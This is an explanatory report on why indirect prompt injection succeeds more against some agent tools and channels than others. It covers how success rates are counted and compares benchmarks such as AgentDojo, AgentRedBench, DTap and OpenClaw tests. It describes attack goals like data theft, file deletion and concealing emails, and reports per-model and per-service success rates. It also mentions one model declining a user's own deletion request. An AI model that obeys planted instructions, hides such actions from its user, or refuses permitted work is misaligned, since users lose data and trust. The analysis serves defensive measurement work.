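# Why injected instructions succeed more against some agent tools than others

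## What a planted instruction asks for, and how success is counted

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software tools and reading what they return. In an indirect prompt injection attack, an outsider plants an instruction in content that the agent will read while working for its user, such as an email or a web page, and the agent sometimes acts on it as if the user had asked. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking and gives theft of the user's sensitive data as one typical aim. Agents carry out some planted requests far more often than others, depending on the action requested. Explaining that gap requires clear terms because published figures don't all measure the same thing.

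### An inbox with one bad email

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request and a description of each available tool, then writes either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a request to a piece of software, with arguments such as the recipient and body of an email. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then reads the whole input and writes its next call or its answer.

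Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. The assistant calls a tool that fetches recent messages, which returns ten emails from colleagues and one from a stranger. The stranger's email asks the assistant to add an entry to the user's calendar. The model receives both requests as text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents under attack, attributes the problem to language models having no formal way to tell instructions from data. The model has to work out from context that only the first request came from its user.

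*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with a scenario very close to this one. A user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing message contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user gets a summary with no hint that anything is missing.

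### Where the text lies and what it requests

The delivery channel is where the planted text is located, and the target action is what the text tries to make the agent do. In the inbox example, the channel is an email body and the target action is creating a calendar entry. The same email could instead ask the agent to delete a file, and that request could also be planted in a calendar description or a wiki page. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), a test of agents connected to 24 workplace services, describes hostile text as arriving when the agent reads from one service and the harm as happening when it writes to another.

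"Email is vulnerable" can mean that agents often follow instructions planted in emails, whatever the instructions ask for, or that attackers can easily make agents send emails, wherever the request came from. The first is a reason to screen incoming mail, and the second is a reason to guard the sending tool. A chart of success rates "by tool" is of little use unless readers know which of these it shows. AgentDojo is designed to distinguish the two, since each of its security tests specifies the attacker's goal separately from where the planted text goes.

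Target actions also differ in whether they change anything outside the conversation. An attacker with an answer-only goal wants the agent to tell its user something different. A state-changing goal requires the agent to alter, send, buy or delete something. The contract-deadline scenario includes both kinds of goal, since leaving the email out of the summary changes only the answer, while marking it as read changes the mailbox.

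### Five stages and their product

For a state-changing request to succeed, the agent has to read the planted text. It has to accept the request as part of the job. It must then not balk: models learn in training to refuse, question or ask before some actions with serious consequences. The software around the model has to permit the tool call, and the agent has to carry the action out correctly. The probability of success is then a product:

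P(success) = P(read) × P(accepted | read) × P(no hesitation | read, accepted) × P(permitted | all of the above) × P(carried out correctly | all of the above)

The bar means "given that". The equation is exact because it follows from the chain rule of probability, and it does not assume that the stages are independent. Each factor applies only to the cases that got through every earlier stage.

The following figures are invented and only illustrate how the product behaves. One email contains an instruction to create a calendar entry, and another in the same inbox contains an instruction to delete a file.

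| Stage | Calendar entry | File deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Accepted as part of the job | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Not stopped by hesitation | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Permitted | 1 | 0.5 |
| Carried out correctly | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | about 46% | about 5% |

The channel is the same in both columns, but one request succeeds nine times as often as the other. Hesitation accounts for a factor of 4.5 and permission for a factor of 2. The 0.6 for acceptance, used for both requests, is probably too high for the deletion, since few people who want a summary of their inbox also want a file deleted.

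*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports real counts for a similar chain, from a contest in which participants wrote emails to make a simulated email assistant send a particular message to a particular address. In the first phase, participants submitted about 371,000 emails. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of them, and 180,000 of those got past the contest's defences. Of these, 7,200 triggered the sending tool, 6,100 with the right recipient and 3,000 with the right content as well. The share of emails that passed each step, among those that had passed the one before, was 98%, 50%, 4%, 85% and 49%, so 0.8% of submitted emails passed all five.

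The 4% covers only emails that the defences missed. The defences flagged another 183,000 emails, and 34,000 of those, or 19%, triggered the tool. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off here between escaping detection and influencing the model. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, recast the same data as a chain of stages. In their summary table, 50.62% of first-phase emails bypass the defences and 11.11% trigger a tool call. The 11.11% includes emails that the defences caught, so dividing it by the 50.62% gives 22%, more than five times the true rate for undetected emails. The paper's models of the individual transitions avoid this error by using only examples that passed the previous stage.

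### Two factors that are hard to tell apart

The 4% in the contest data covers two of the five stages at once. An undetected email that triggered no tool call may have failed because its request looked out of place, or because the model recognised the request and refused it. The counts don't separate these two causes. In the invented deletion example, the two factors multiply to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, but 0.15 × 0.8 also gives 0.12. In the first case, the request passes as part of the job 60% of the time, and trained caution then blocks 80% of the requests that pass. In the second, the request passes only 15% of the time, and caution blocks 20% of those. A developer who wants to lower the 12% would do different things in the two cases.

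An explicit refusal gives a little evidence of why an attack failed. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 attacked runs of an agent system, of which 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal. In another 21.6%, the planted text reached the model, but the run met the criteria for neither full nor partial success. In those runs, the model may have treated the text as irrelevant, or it may have become suspicious and continued its work without saying so. Even an explicit refusal is ambiguous, since a model can refuse a request because it is unrelated to the task.

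Whether an agent's written reasoning discusses a planted instruction is poor evidence of what the agent will do about it. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut an agent's reasoning off partway and let the model continue several times from the same point. In one banking case, the planted text asked for a password change. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had mentioned neither a password nor the planted text, but the original run and all four continuations went on to change the password. Most of the runs that complied discussed the injection, but so did nearly half of those that resisted.

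Asking the model directly does not isolate hesitation either. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models web pages with planted instructions, once asking whether the page contained an attack and once as part of an ordinary task. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an instruction during the task, the same model had flagged the page in the separate test. Recognising an attack when asked evidently does not always make a model cautious during a task, but the comparison does not show whether the model recognised the attack while doing the task.

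The last factor is easier to observe, at least when the logs record tool calls. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after falling for the injection, which makes these models look safer than they are.

### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal, and researchers have to decide what counts as reaching it. One AgentDojo goal asks a travel agent to book an expensive hotel and also to email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o never did both, though it often did one. The DeepSeek Harness assessment scored its runs by two methods, which gave similar counts of full successes (819 and 772) but very different counts of partial ones (298 and 1,060). Dingeto and Leeney include partial successes in their headline rate, so their figures are higher than they would be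 if only full successes in the same runs counted.

The choice of denominator is a larger difficulty. A per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. A per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, where a scenario fixes the user's task, the location of the planted text and the target action. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold difference. Counted by scenario, attacks succeeded in 13 of 37 against Opus and in all 37 against Gemini, a less than threefold difference. The per-attempt rate is more relevant when an attacker gets only one try, and the per-scenario rate when the attacker can keep sending emails.

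If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a simple formula links the one-try and k-try rates. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The invented deletion request succeeds on about 5% of tries, so its twelve-try rate is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%, which the calendar request reached in a single try. Someone who compared the twelve-try rate for deletions with the one-try rate for calendar entries would wrongly conclude that the two are equally dangerous.

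Published work does compare success rates that were counted differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in research on jailbreaks, which are attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output from a model. One method had a reported rate of 0.89 and another 0.31, but the first was allowed 392 responses per request and the second only one. If each try had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries would succeed at least once with probability 0.98. The unit being counted can also change within a single paper. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) defines its rate as a fraction of attempts, then runs each attack three times and records a success if any run works. Its 92.2% for indirect injection would correspond to roughly 57% per attempt if the tries were independent and equally likely to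 succeed.

Repeated attempts are seldom independent. If every inbox carries the same 5% risk, the chance of at least one success in twelve tries is 46%. If one inbox in twenty always gives way and the other nineteen never do, the average risk is also 5%, but it stays there however many tries are made. The Opus result looks more like the second case. Participants made about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, or some 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, we would expect around 30 broken scenarios, but participants broke only 13. Uneven effort across scenarios may explain part of the shortfall.

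Jia and colleagues reran agents from the moment they first read the planted text to measure how much the outcome varies when the same situation is repeated. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, differences between situations accounted for 91% of the variance in outcomes when the model answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the same situation nearly always ended the same way. With reasoning, the share fell to 62%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was about half even without reasoning. How much an attacker gains by sending the same text again therefore depends on the model and its settings.

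Real attackers would also change the text. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses the agent's response to revise the text after each failure, so p can rise from one try to the next. In a small comparison by Dingeto and Leeney, retrying added 13.6 percentage points over a single try and revising added another 8.3, though the interval for the second figure was −4 to +21. NIST suggests that testing over several attempts may give more realistic results, and it also suggests looking at results task by task.

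Results from Chen and colleagues show how far off the formula can be. They first replayed planted texts unchanged, then allowed up to 64 tries per task, with revisions. The attack success rate rose from 2.05% to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, where the formula would have predicted 73%, and from 0.49% to 65.23% against GPT-5.5, where it would have predicted 27%. Attacks on GPT-5.5 therefore succeeded about a quarter as often as attacks on Sonnet 5 on a single replay, but about twice as often with up to 64 adaptive tries. A comparison between two target actions can reverse in the same way unless both were tested with the same number of tries and the same freedom to revise.

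## Measured success across email, calendars, files, chat and code

Researchers began comparing planted requests by their aim in 2024. InjecAgent, a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, divides 1,054 test cases into direct harm to the user and theft of private data. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 was vulnerable in 24% of them. AgentDojo, also from 2024, placed agents in a simulated office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel agency. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely worked when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code to the attacker. An agent sends that email with the same tool as any other email, so there was already some reason to doubt that a single success rate for "email" would mean much.

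### Twelve workplace services

The most detailed figures for individual services come from AgentRedBench. Dingeto and Leeney tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 215 scenarios across 24 services. One of the eight, Claude Haiku 4.5, also wrote the planted text for each scenario and could revise it after a failure, with up to five attempts in total. Attacks at least partly succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, and in 81% against Gemini 3 Flash, the least resistant.

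The extra tries mattered more against some models than others. Successful attacks took 2.41 tries on average against GPT-5.4, compared with 1.07 against Gemini 3 Flash. With a single try per scenario, the gap between these two models would have been wider.

Dingeto and Leeney break the results down for twelve of the services, and only for the OpenAI and Google models. Five of the six models appear below.

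| Service | Scenarios | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code) | 9 | 78% | 78% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Salesforce (customer records) | 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Trello (task boards) | 9 | 100% | 89% | 78% | 89% | 89% |
| Google Calendar | 11 | 64% | 91% | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Slack (chat) | 10 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
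| Jira (issue tracking) | 11 | 55% | 73% | 73% | 82% | 91% |
| Gmail | 12 | 25% | 75% | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| BambooHR (staff records) | 12 | 50% | 67% | 42% | 83% | 100% |
| Outlook Calendar | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| HubSpot (customer records) | 9 | 22% | 33% | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Asana (task management) | 9 | 0% | 56% | 22% | 89% | 11% |
| Intercom (customer support) | 8 | 25% | 12% | 38% | 38% | 25% |

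Gemini 3 Flash is missing because its published per-service column does not fit its overall rate. The column implies 57 successes in the 107 scenarios for these twelve services, while an overall rate of 81% implies about 175 successes in all 215. The other twelve services have only 108 scenarios, too few to account for the remaining 118 successes. In the first run against this model, the attacking model failed 75 times to produce usable text. Dingeto and Leeney fixed the fault and repeated those runs, and the column probably dates from before the repair.

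Trello and Asana do much the same job, and each has nine scenarios. Against GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded in all nine Trello scenarios and in none of the Asana ones. Chance alone would almost never produce such a split, so the two sets of scenarios must differ in some way, but the breakdown doesn't show how. The Asana results also varied by model. Attacks succeeded in eight of the nine scenarios against Gemini 3.1 Pro and in one against the smaller Flash Lite.

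Most of the other differences are less certain. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in three of twelve Gmail scenarios (25%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 53%. They succeeded in eight of ten Slack scenarios (80%), with an interval of about 49% to 94%. Outlook Calendar has only three scenarios. If the true rate there were 60%, close to the figure for Google Calendar, all three attacks would still fail about 6% of the time.

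How Dingeto and Leeney chose their scenarios is a bigger problem for ranking services. They started with 1,731 candidates and kept those in which an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks on Haiku worked in 60% of the candidate scenarios for Slack and 10% of those for Gmail. The filter would discard the failures for both services, removing the difference that a ranking should capture. The table instead measures how well attacks that worked on Haiku carry over to other models. Dingeto and Leeney describe their absolute rates as upper bounds and base their conclusions on the order of the models.

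Even with the same scenarios, the weakest services differ from model to model. A rank correlation is 1 when the services fall in the same order of weakness for two models and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Across the twelve services, it is 0.88 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, 0.52 between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.09 between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Part of the difference may arise because OpenAI's interface accepts at most 128 tool definitions. Jira has 316 and Intercom 332, so the OpenAI models worked with shortened lists for those services.

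### Email, GitHub and Slack with the same mix of goals

Comparing services is fairer when each faces the same kinds of attack. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated versions of email, GitHub and Slack. In each, it tested seven models on 27 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The goals were split equally between stealing data, sabotaging someone's reputation and removing data.

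The paper's main attack succeeded 69.8% of the time in email, 59.3% in GitHub and 55.0% in Slack. Lee and colleagues also tested five other attack methods for comparison, but with those, GitHub had the highest success rate every time. For four of the five, the rate was 37% to 51% in GitHub, 24% to 37% in email and 13% to 19% in Slack. The fifth method was much weaker, succeeding 13.8% of the time in GitHub, 1.6% in email and never in Slack.

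Slack always ranked last, but whether email or GitHub ranked first depended on the attack. Success rates also varied more by attack than by service. Email's rate alone ranged from 1.6% to 69.8%, while the widest gap between two services under any one attack was 35 points. A company that tested its email and chat agents with different attacks could easily mistake a difference between attacks for a difference between services.

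The success rate for removing data can vary with the tool, so a single rate for that action could be misleading. Under the main attack, injected requests to remove data succeeded in 73% of cases in GitHub and 54% in Slack. Each figure covers 63 combinations of model, task and goal, so the difference is 12 cases. That gap is moderately large, but the cases share models and tasks, so the effective sample behind each figure is smaller than 63.

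These results partly conflict with AgentRedBench. Lee and colleagues found Slack safer than email under every attack they tried, but in AgentRedBench, Slack has a higher attack success rate than Gmail for all three OpenAI models and a lower one for both Gemini models. Small numbers might explain some of the difference, and the filter on Haiku might explain more.

### People attacking three kinds of agent

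In both of those benchmarks, software composed or refined the attacks. The public competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues used human attackers. Its 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The agent used specialised tools, such as those for shopping, health care or home automation, in 18 of the competition's 41 scenarios. It worked on a software project in another 15 and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in the remaining eight.

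Attempts succeeded 4.82% of the time in the tool-use scenarios, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. Dziemian and colleagues give 95% intervals within ±0.2 percentage points, but these are narrow only because there were so many attempts. A small number of skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the results, and people could reuse text that had worked elsewhere. The computer-use figure also comes from at most eight scenarios, and a different eight might well have given a rate above the tool-use rate or below the coding rate.

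Tool use isn't the most vulnerable setting for every model. Dziemian and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.5 as the only exception, with attack success rates of 1.1% for computer use and 0.6% for tool use. But their figures show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an exception, with a much larger gap between 16.2% for computer use and 8.9% for tool use. The 16.2% rate must have raised the pooled figure for computer use considerably. That figure excludes three other models because they can't process images.

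Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so the pooled rates give more weight to those that attracted more attempts. If people had tried Gemini's computer-use scenarios twice as often, the rate for computer use would have gone up even though no model had become weaker. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between how many attackers a model drew and how often attacks on it succeeded. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people. This makes the ranking of models somewhat more trustworthy, but the ranking of settings could still reflect which scenarios people chose to attack.

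Two features of the competition make its rates hard to compare with others. In nearly all scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final message also kept the attack hidden from the user. A setting could therefore look safer because agents there tended to report what they had done. Participants also knew much more than most attackers would, including the conversation so far and the exact target action. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding had the lowest success rate because they built those scenarios from real transcripts, which may resemble the material that developers use in safety training, but they did not test this explanation.

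*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for agents that work at a command line. Averaged over 19 models, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the outcome and in 15.4% when automated checks did. By the first measure, individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The tests differ too much to conclude that coding agents are eight times as vulnerable as the competition indicated. INFUSE does not require the attack to stay hidden, and its models include some very small ones, such as Llama 3.2 3B. Its attacks are also prepared in advance, whereas the competition's total includes every exploratory attempt participants made.

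The agents in INFUSE have a single tool, which runs one shell command per turn. They use it to read files, edit code, install packages and contact other machines. All 56 attack scenarios, which include leaking credentials, rewriting a project's history and creating administrator accounts, go through this tool. For agents of this kind, success rates therefore can't show which tool is most at risk, and any useful breakdown has to be by target action or by where the planted text lies.

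### Skill files, email and web pages

Wei and colleagues varied where the planted text appeared, putting it in an email, a web page or a skill file across 120 scenarios. A skill file is a set of standing instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They tested five models in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer with access to files, email and code. Conversations ran up to 64 turns, and the agent met the planted text only after about 45 turns of ordinary work. The researchers ran each scenario three times and counted the majority outcome.

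| Model in OpenClaw | Skill file | Email | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |

The order is the same for all five models. Wei and colleagues attribute it to trust: an agent treats a skill file as part of its own instructions, an email as a message from someone its user may know, and a web page as outside material. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because the researchers wrote and refined the planted texts separately for each channel and the skill-file texts may have been better attacks.

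Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) removed this difficulty in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* by putting the same text in two places. They tested 13 models in AgentDojo's four settings, with the text either in a tool's output, where most benchmarks put injected text, or in the tool's description, which the model reads before it decides what to call. An outsider can control a description by supplying the tool or tampering with it. The user's task, the attacker's goal and the test for success stayed the same.

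Moving the injected text from the tool output to the tool description greatly changed the success rate for some models, though not always in the same direction. The rate rose from 8.8% to 74.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and fell from 54.9% to 6.8% against GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Flash would therefore look much safer than GPT-4.1 to someone who tested only tool outputs, and much less safe to someone who tested only descriptions.

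These 13 models form 78 pairs, and 35 pairs (45%) changed order between the two conditions. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half would change order. The 95% interval of 39.7% to 52.6% includes 50%, so the data are compatible with no relation. The share of pairs that changed order was 38.5% for travel, 48.7% for Slack, 55.1% for banking and 57.7% for the office workspace.

Each model's weaknesses tended to carry over between settings, though. Sakib and colleagues identified the riskier place for injected text for each model in three of the settings, then used that to predict the riskier place in the fourth, and were right in 40 of 52 cases. A model that is weak to text in tool descriptions at a bank will probably be weak to it in Slack too. A ranking of services would not show this pattern, because it depends on the model and the delivery channel.

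The size of the effect also varied widely between models. For each model, Sakib and colleagues calculated how much the usual test, which covers only tool outputs, would understate the worse of its two rates. The median was only 1.4 percentage points. The average was 9.1, much of it due to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4.

### The same model in other software

The software around the model can also change which channels attacks succeed through most often. Wei and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two alternatives to OpenClaw. In Nanobot, a lighter assistant, attacks through email succeeded most often, at 62.5%, followed by skill files at 50.0% and web pages at 33.3%. In NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw with extra restrictions on file and network access, skill files and email tied at 58.3%, followed by web pages at 20.8%.

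This evidence is weaker than it looks. With the full benchmark's 40 scenarios per channel, every rate should be a multiple of 2.5%, as the OpenClaw rates are. The rates for the two alternatives include 33.3%, 58.3% and 20.8%, which fit 24 scenarios per channel much better. If Wei and colleagues ran a smaller set on these two, then email injections succeeded in 15 scenarios in Nanobot and skill-file injections in 12. The comparison with OpenClaw would also involve different scenarios, not just different software.

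Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran many more attacks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. DTap simulates more than 50 services in 14 domains and has 1,998 tasks in which an outsider attacks an agent working for an innocent user. Chen and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and agent software, and the table shows results for five of them in eight of the domains. Each domain has between 107 and 200 of these tasks, so sampling error is below ten points either way.

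| Domain | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Google ADK with Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | OpenClaw with GPT-5.2 | OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workflow | 35.8% | 65.9% | 63.1% | 26.1% | 42.4% |
| Customer records | 40.6% | 69.9% | 66.4% | 50.9% | 32.4% |
| Code | 56.0% | 77.9% | 79.3% | 65.3% | 7.9% |
| Files | 17.6% | 59.5% | 44.3% | 20.0% | 6.8% |
| Finance | 7.1% | 60.0% | 40.4% | 26.2% | 15.5% |
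| Legal | 26.6% | 56.3% | 66.2% | 65.0% | 40.7% |
| Research | 0.0% | 16.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Windows | 7.7% | 13.9% | 13.0% | 9.6% | 2.1% |
| All 14 domains | 25.2% | 55.7% | 46.7% | 35.6% | 17.7% |

Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's Agents SDK to OpenClaw cut the success rate of injected instructions in office workflow from 63.1% to 26.1% but left the rate for legal work almost unchanged. The two domains were about equally exposed in the Agents SDK, but legal work was more than twice as exposed in OpenClaw. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 within OpenClaw had an even larger effect, cutting the rate for code from 65.3% to 7.9% while raising the rate for office workflow.

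Chen and colleagues take the comparison between the SDK and OpenClaw as evidence that software design strongly affects security. Their procedure leaves room for doubt, because they tuned the attacks until they worked on a stand-in agent (their example is GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI Agents SDK) and then replayed them on everything else. Attacks tuned to one piece of software would probably work less well on another, even if the second were no safer. Tuning the attacks to OpenClaw might give a different result.

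The DTap figures also don't fully support Chen and colleagues' introduction, which describes communication services such as Gmail and Calendar as the most susceptible and financial and travel services as less so. Claude Code fits that pattern, with rates of 7.1% for finance and 11.7% for travel, but Gemini 3 Pro doesn't. Travel was Gemini's worst domain, at 84.2%, and finance was above its average. Comparing domains is further complicated because each rate combines attacks that arrive by several routes, including tool descriptions and skill files as well as the content of the services.

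### How far the rankings agree

A few differences between tools do recur. In the AgentRedBench table, attacks succeed at least as often on GitHub as on Gmail for all five models, and Lee and colleagues found higher success on GitHub than on email with five of their six attack methods. In DTap, success rates for research and Windows tasks were at most 17.3% in all eight combinations. For every model that Wei and colleagues tested in OpenClaw, injections succeeded more often in a skill file than in an email or on a web page. In DTap, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 83.3% of the time through skill files and 26.7% through content in the surrounding services.

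Results differ most clearly for code. It was the safest of three settings in the competition. In DTap, it had the highest attack success rate of the eight tabulated domains for four of the five combinations and one of the lower rates for the fifth. Whether Slack or email has the higher rate depends on the benchmark and, within AgentRedBench, on the model family.

Even with the scenarios fixed, knowing that one involves Intercom rather than GitHub would help predict whether the attack worked. If each cell of the AgentRedBench table counts equally, the service accounts for just over half of the variance and the model for about a tenth. The rest comes from particular combinations of the two, or from chance. But Dingeto and Leeney selected these twelve services because their rates were either high or uneven, which exaggerates the differences. Every column also uses the same few scenarios for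 each service, so an apparent weakness of Trello may be a weakness to nine particular requests. Another company's Trello agent will meet different ones.

A service's name also doesn't show what the attacker wants. In one of AgentRedBench's worked examples, filed under Salesforce, the planted text is in a customer's record and the target action is an email to the wrong address. Guarding the tools that write to Salesforce would not stop that email. In 92 of the 215 scenarios, the attacker's goal is only to get a link into the agent's reply, so a service's success rate can combine harmless-looking summaries with messages the agent actually sends.

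Wei and colleagues report results by both channel and action. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw, success rates varied more by action. Rates across the three channels ranged from 20% to 55%. By action, attacks succeeded in 65% of scenarios aimed at data theft, 30% to 35% of those aimed at changing a configuration or substituting a recipient, and none of those aimed at forwarding credentials or destroying something. GPT-5.1 carried out each of those last two kinds of action in 60% to 63% of scenarios. Sonnet's 45% rate for email therefore averages over actions it usually carried out and some it never did.

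## Whether the agent reads the text and can carry out the action

An attack can fail even if the model doesn't reject the planted request. The agent may finish its task before it opens the email or file containing the request, or it may try the requested action and get it wrong. Whether the agent reads the text, the first factor in the product, depends on the user's task and where the text is. This factor can explain why one delivery channel is riskier than another, but not why two requests planted in the same email have different success rates. Whether the agent can carry out the action, the last factor, depends much more on the action itself.

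### Moving the same request to a later tool result

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied only how early the agent would encounter a planted request. The study has 20 scenarios, four in each of five categories: leaking calendar data, redirecting email, leaking files, raising access privileges and deleting data. Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary task that uses three tools in sequence, such as searching for a file, reading it and writing a note. Rashidi added the planted text to the first tool's result in one set of runs, to the second tool's result in another, and so on. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a call to a tool that could be used for the attack.

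The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Position of the planted text | Runs that got far enough to read it | Successful attacks | Success among runs that got far enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 67% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 57% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0% |

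The success rate fell by a factor of 3 when the injected text was in the second result instead of the first, mostly because the agent often finished before reaching the text. This happened in 13 of 20 such runs. The share of runs in which the agent read the text fell by a factor of 2.6, while the success rate among those runs fell by a factor of only 1.2.

The drop from 20% to 10% needs a different explanation, since seven runs got far enough in each case. Rashidi suggests that harmless results from earlier tools make a model harder to divert, but also notes that tasks with more steps may differ in other ways. Chance alone could explain a difference of four successes against two. The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions are mostly due to the design, because no task needed a fourth tool.

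Rashidi repeated the experiment with limits of three and seven turns instead of five, and the rates at the second and third positions stayed at 20% and 10%, so the agent was not running out of turns.

The middle column is an estimate. Rashidi assumed an agent had read the second result if it made at least two tool calls, which can be wrong when an agent calls tools out of order. A software bug also kept the planted text from reaching the agent in five combinations of scenario and position. Judging by the tool lists, all five were at the second or third position, so the rates there may be slightly too low.

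### File contents and calendar questions

In one calendar scenario, the user asked what meetings were scheduled for the week. The agent emailed the attacker when the planted text was in the calendar result. When the text was in the contact list, the second tool in the sequence, the agent answered the question from the calendar and never opened the contact list.

The agent has less chance to stop early in a file task. To find and summarise a financial report, it has to search for the file and then read it, so it still reads text planted in the second tool result. Attacks planted there succeeded in three of the four file scenarios, one of the four email scenarios, and none of the other twelve.

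The results by scenario suggest that the tool matters more here than its position. In all four file scenarios, the attack succeeded when the text was in the result of the file-reading tool, which came first in one scenario and second in three. In those three, the attack succeeded only once when the text was in the search results. Two deletion scenarios also have the file-reading tool second, but the attack through that tool failed both times, perhaps because an agent can delete a file without reading it.

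Twelve of the 18 successes came from the first tool result, and Rashidi recommends screening at least that result, plus the second for file tasks. The two-thirds share depends on having tested every position equally often, but an attacker who expects the agent to summarise a document would put the injected text in that document.

### Why four cases cannot rank a category

When the injected text was in the first result, attacks succeeded in three of four scenarios each for calendars and email, and two of four each for files, privileges and deletion. One table in the paper gives 75% for files, but that is the rate at the second position. These counts may not support ranking calendars and email above the other categories.

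With four runs per category, a single scenario changes a category's success rate by 25 percentage points. The 95% interval for three successes in four runs is about 30% to 95%, and for two in four it is about 15% to 85%. If every category had a true success rate of 60%, chance alone would spread the five counts more widely than this about 80% of the time.

Changing the wording of the planted text also changed how the tools ranked. With a plain request, deletion had the most successes, two in four scenarios, and calendars had none. Two other wordings each succeeded in three of the four deletion scenarios. Rashidi writes that no wording succeeded in five scenarios, two of them deletions, and suggests that their requests were too remote from the user's task. The raw counts contradict the first claim, because a wording that succeeded in three of four deletion scenarios must have succeeded in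 at least one of those two.

In the wording experiment, the model read the injected text in 18 or 19 of 20 runs for each of four wordings, but the number of successful injections ranged from 5 to 15. The wording changed what the model did after reading the request but had almost no effect on whether the model read it.

### An agent that hardly uses its tools

Rashidi ran the same scenarios with Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attack succeeded at any position. When the planted instructions were in the first tool result, Haiku called no tool in nine of the 20 runs, so it can't have read them in those runs. In the other 11, it called at least one tool but did not follow the planted instructions.

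| Category, text in first result | No tool called | Tool called, attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 1 | 3 |
| Email | 2 | 2 |
| Files | 2 | 2 |
| Privileges | 0 | 4 |
| Deletion | 4 | 0 |

The attack success rate was zero in both the privilege and deletion scenarios, but for different reasons. In the privilege scenarios, Haiku used its tools every time and the attack still failed. In the deletion scenarios, it declined the user's own request, said that it lacked permission, or recommended doing the job by hand. Those four deletion runs are evidence that Haiku is cautious about deleting things, but not of how it would treat a planted request to delete something.

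The results for later positions are even less informative, because Haiku made more than one tool call in only 18 of the 120 runs (including 20 without an attack). In one calendar run, it described the user's meetings without looking at the calendar, so it couldn't have read any injected text there, but its answer was of little use to the user.

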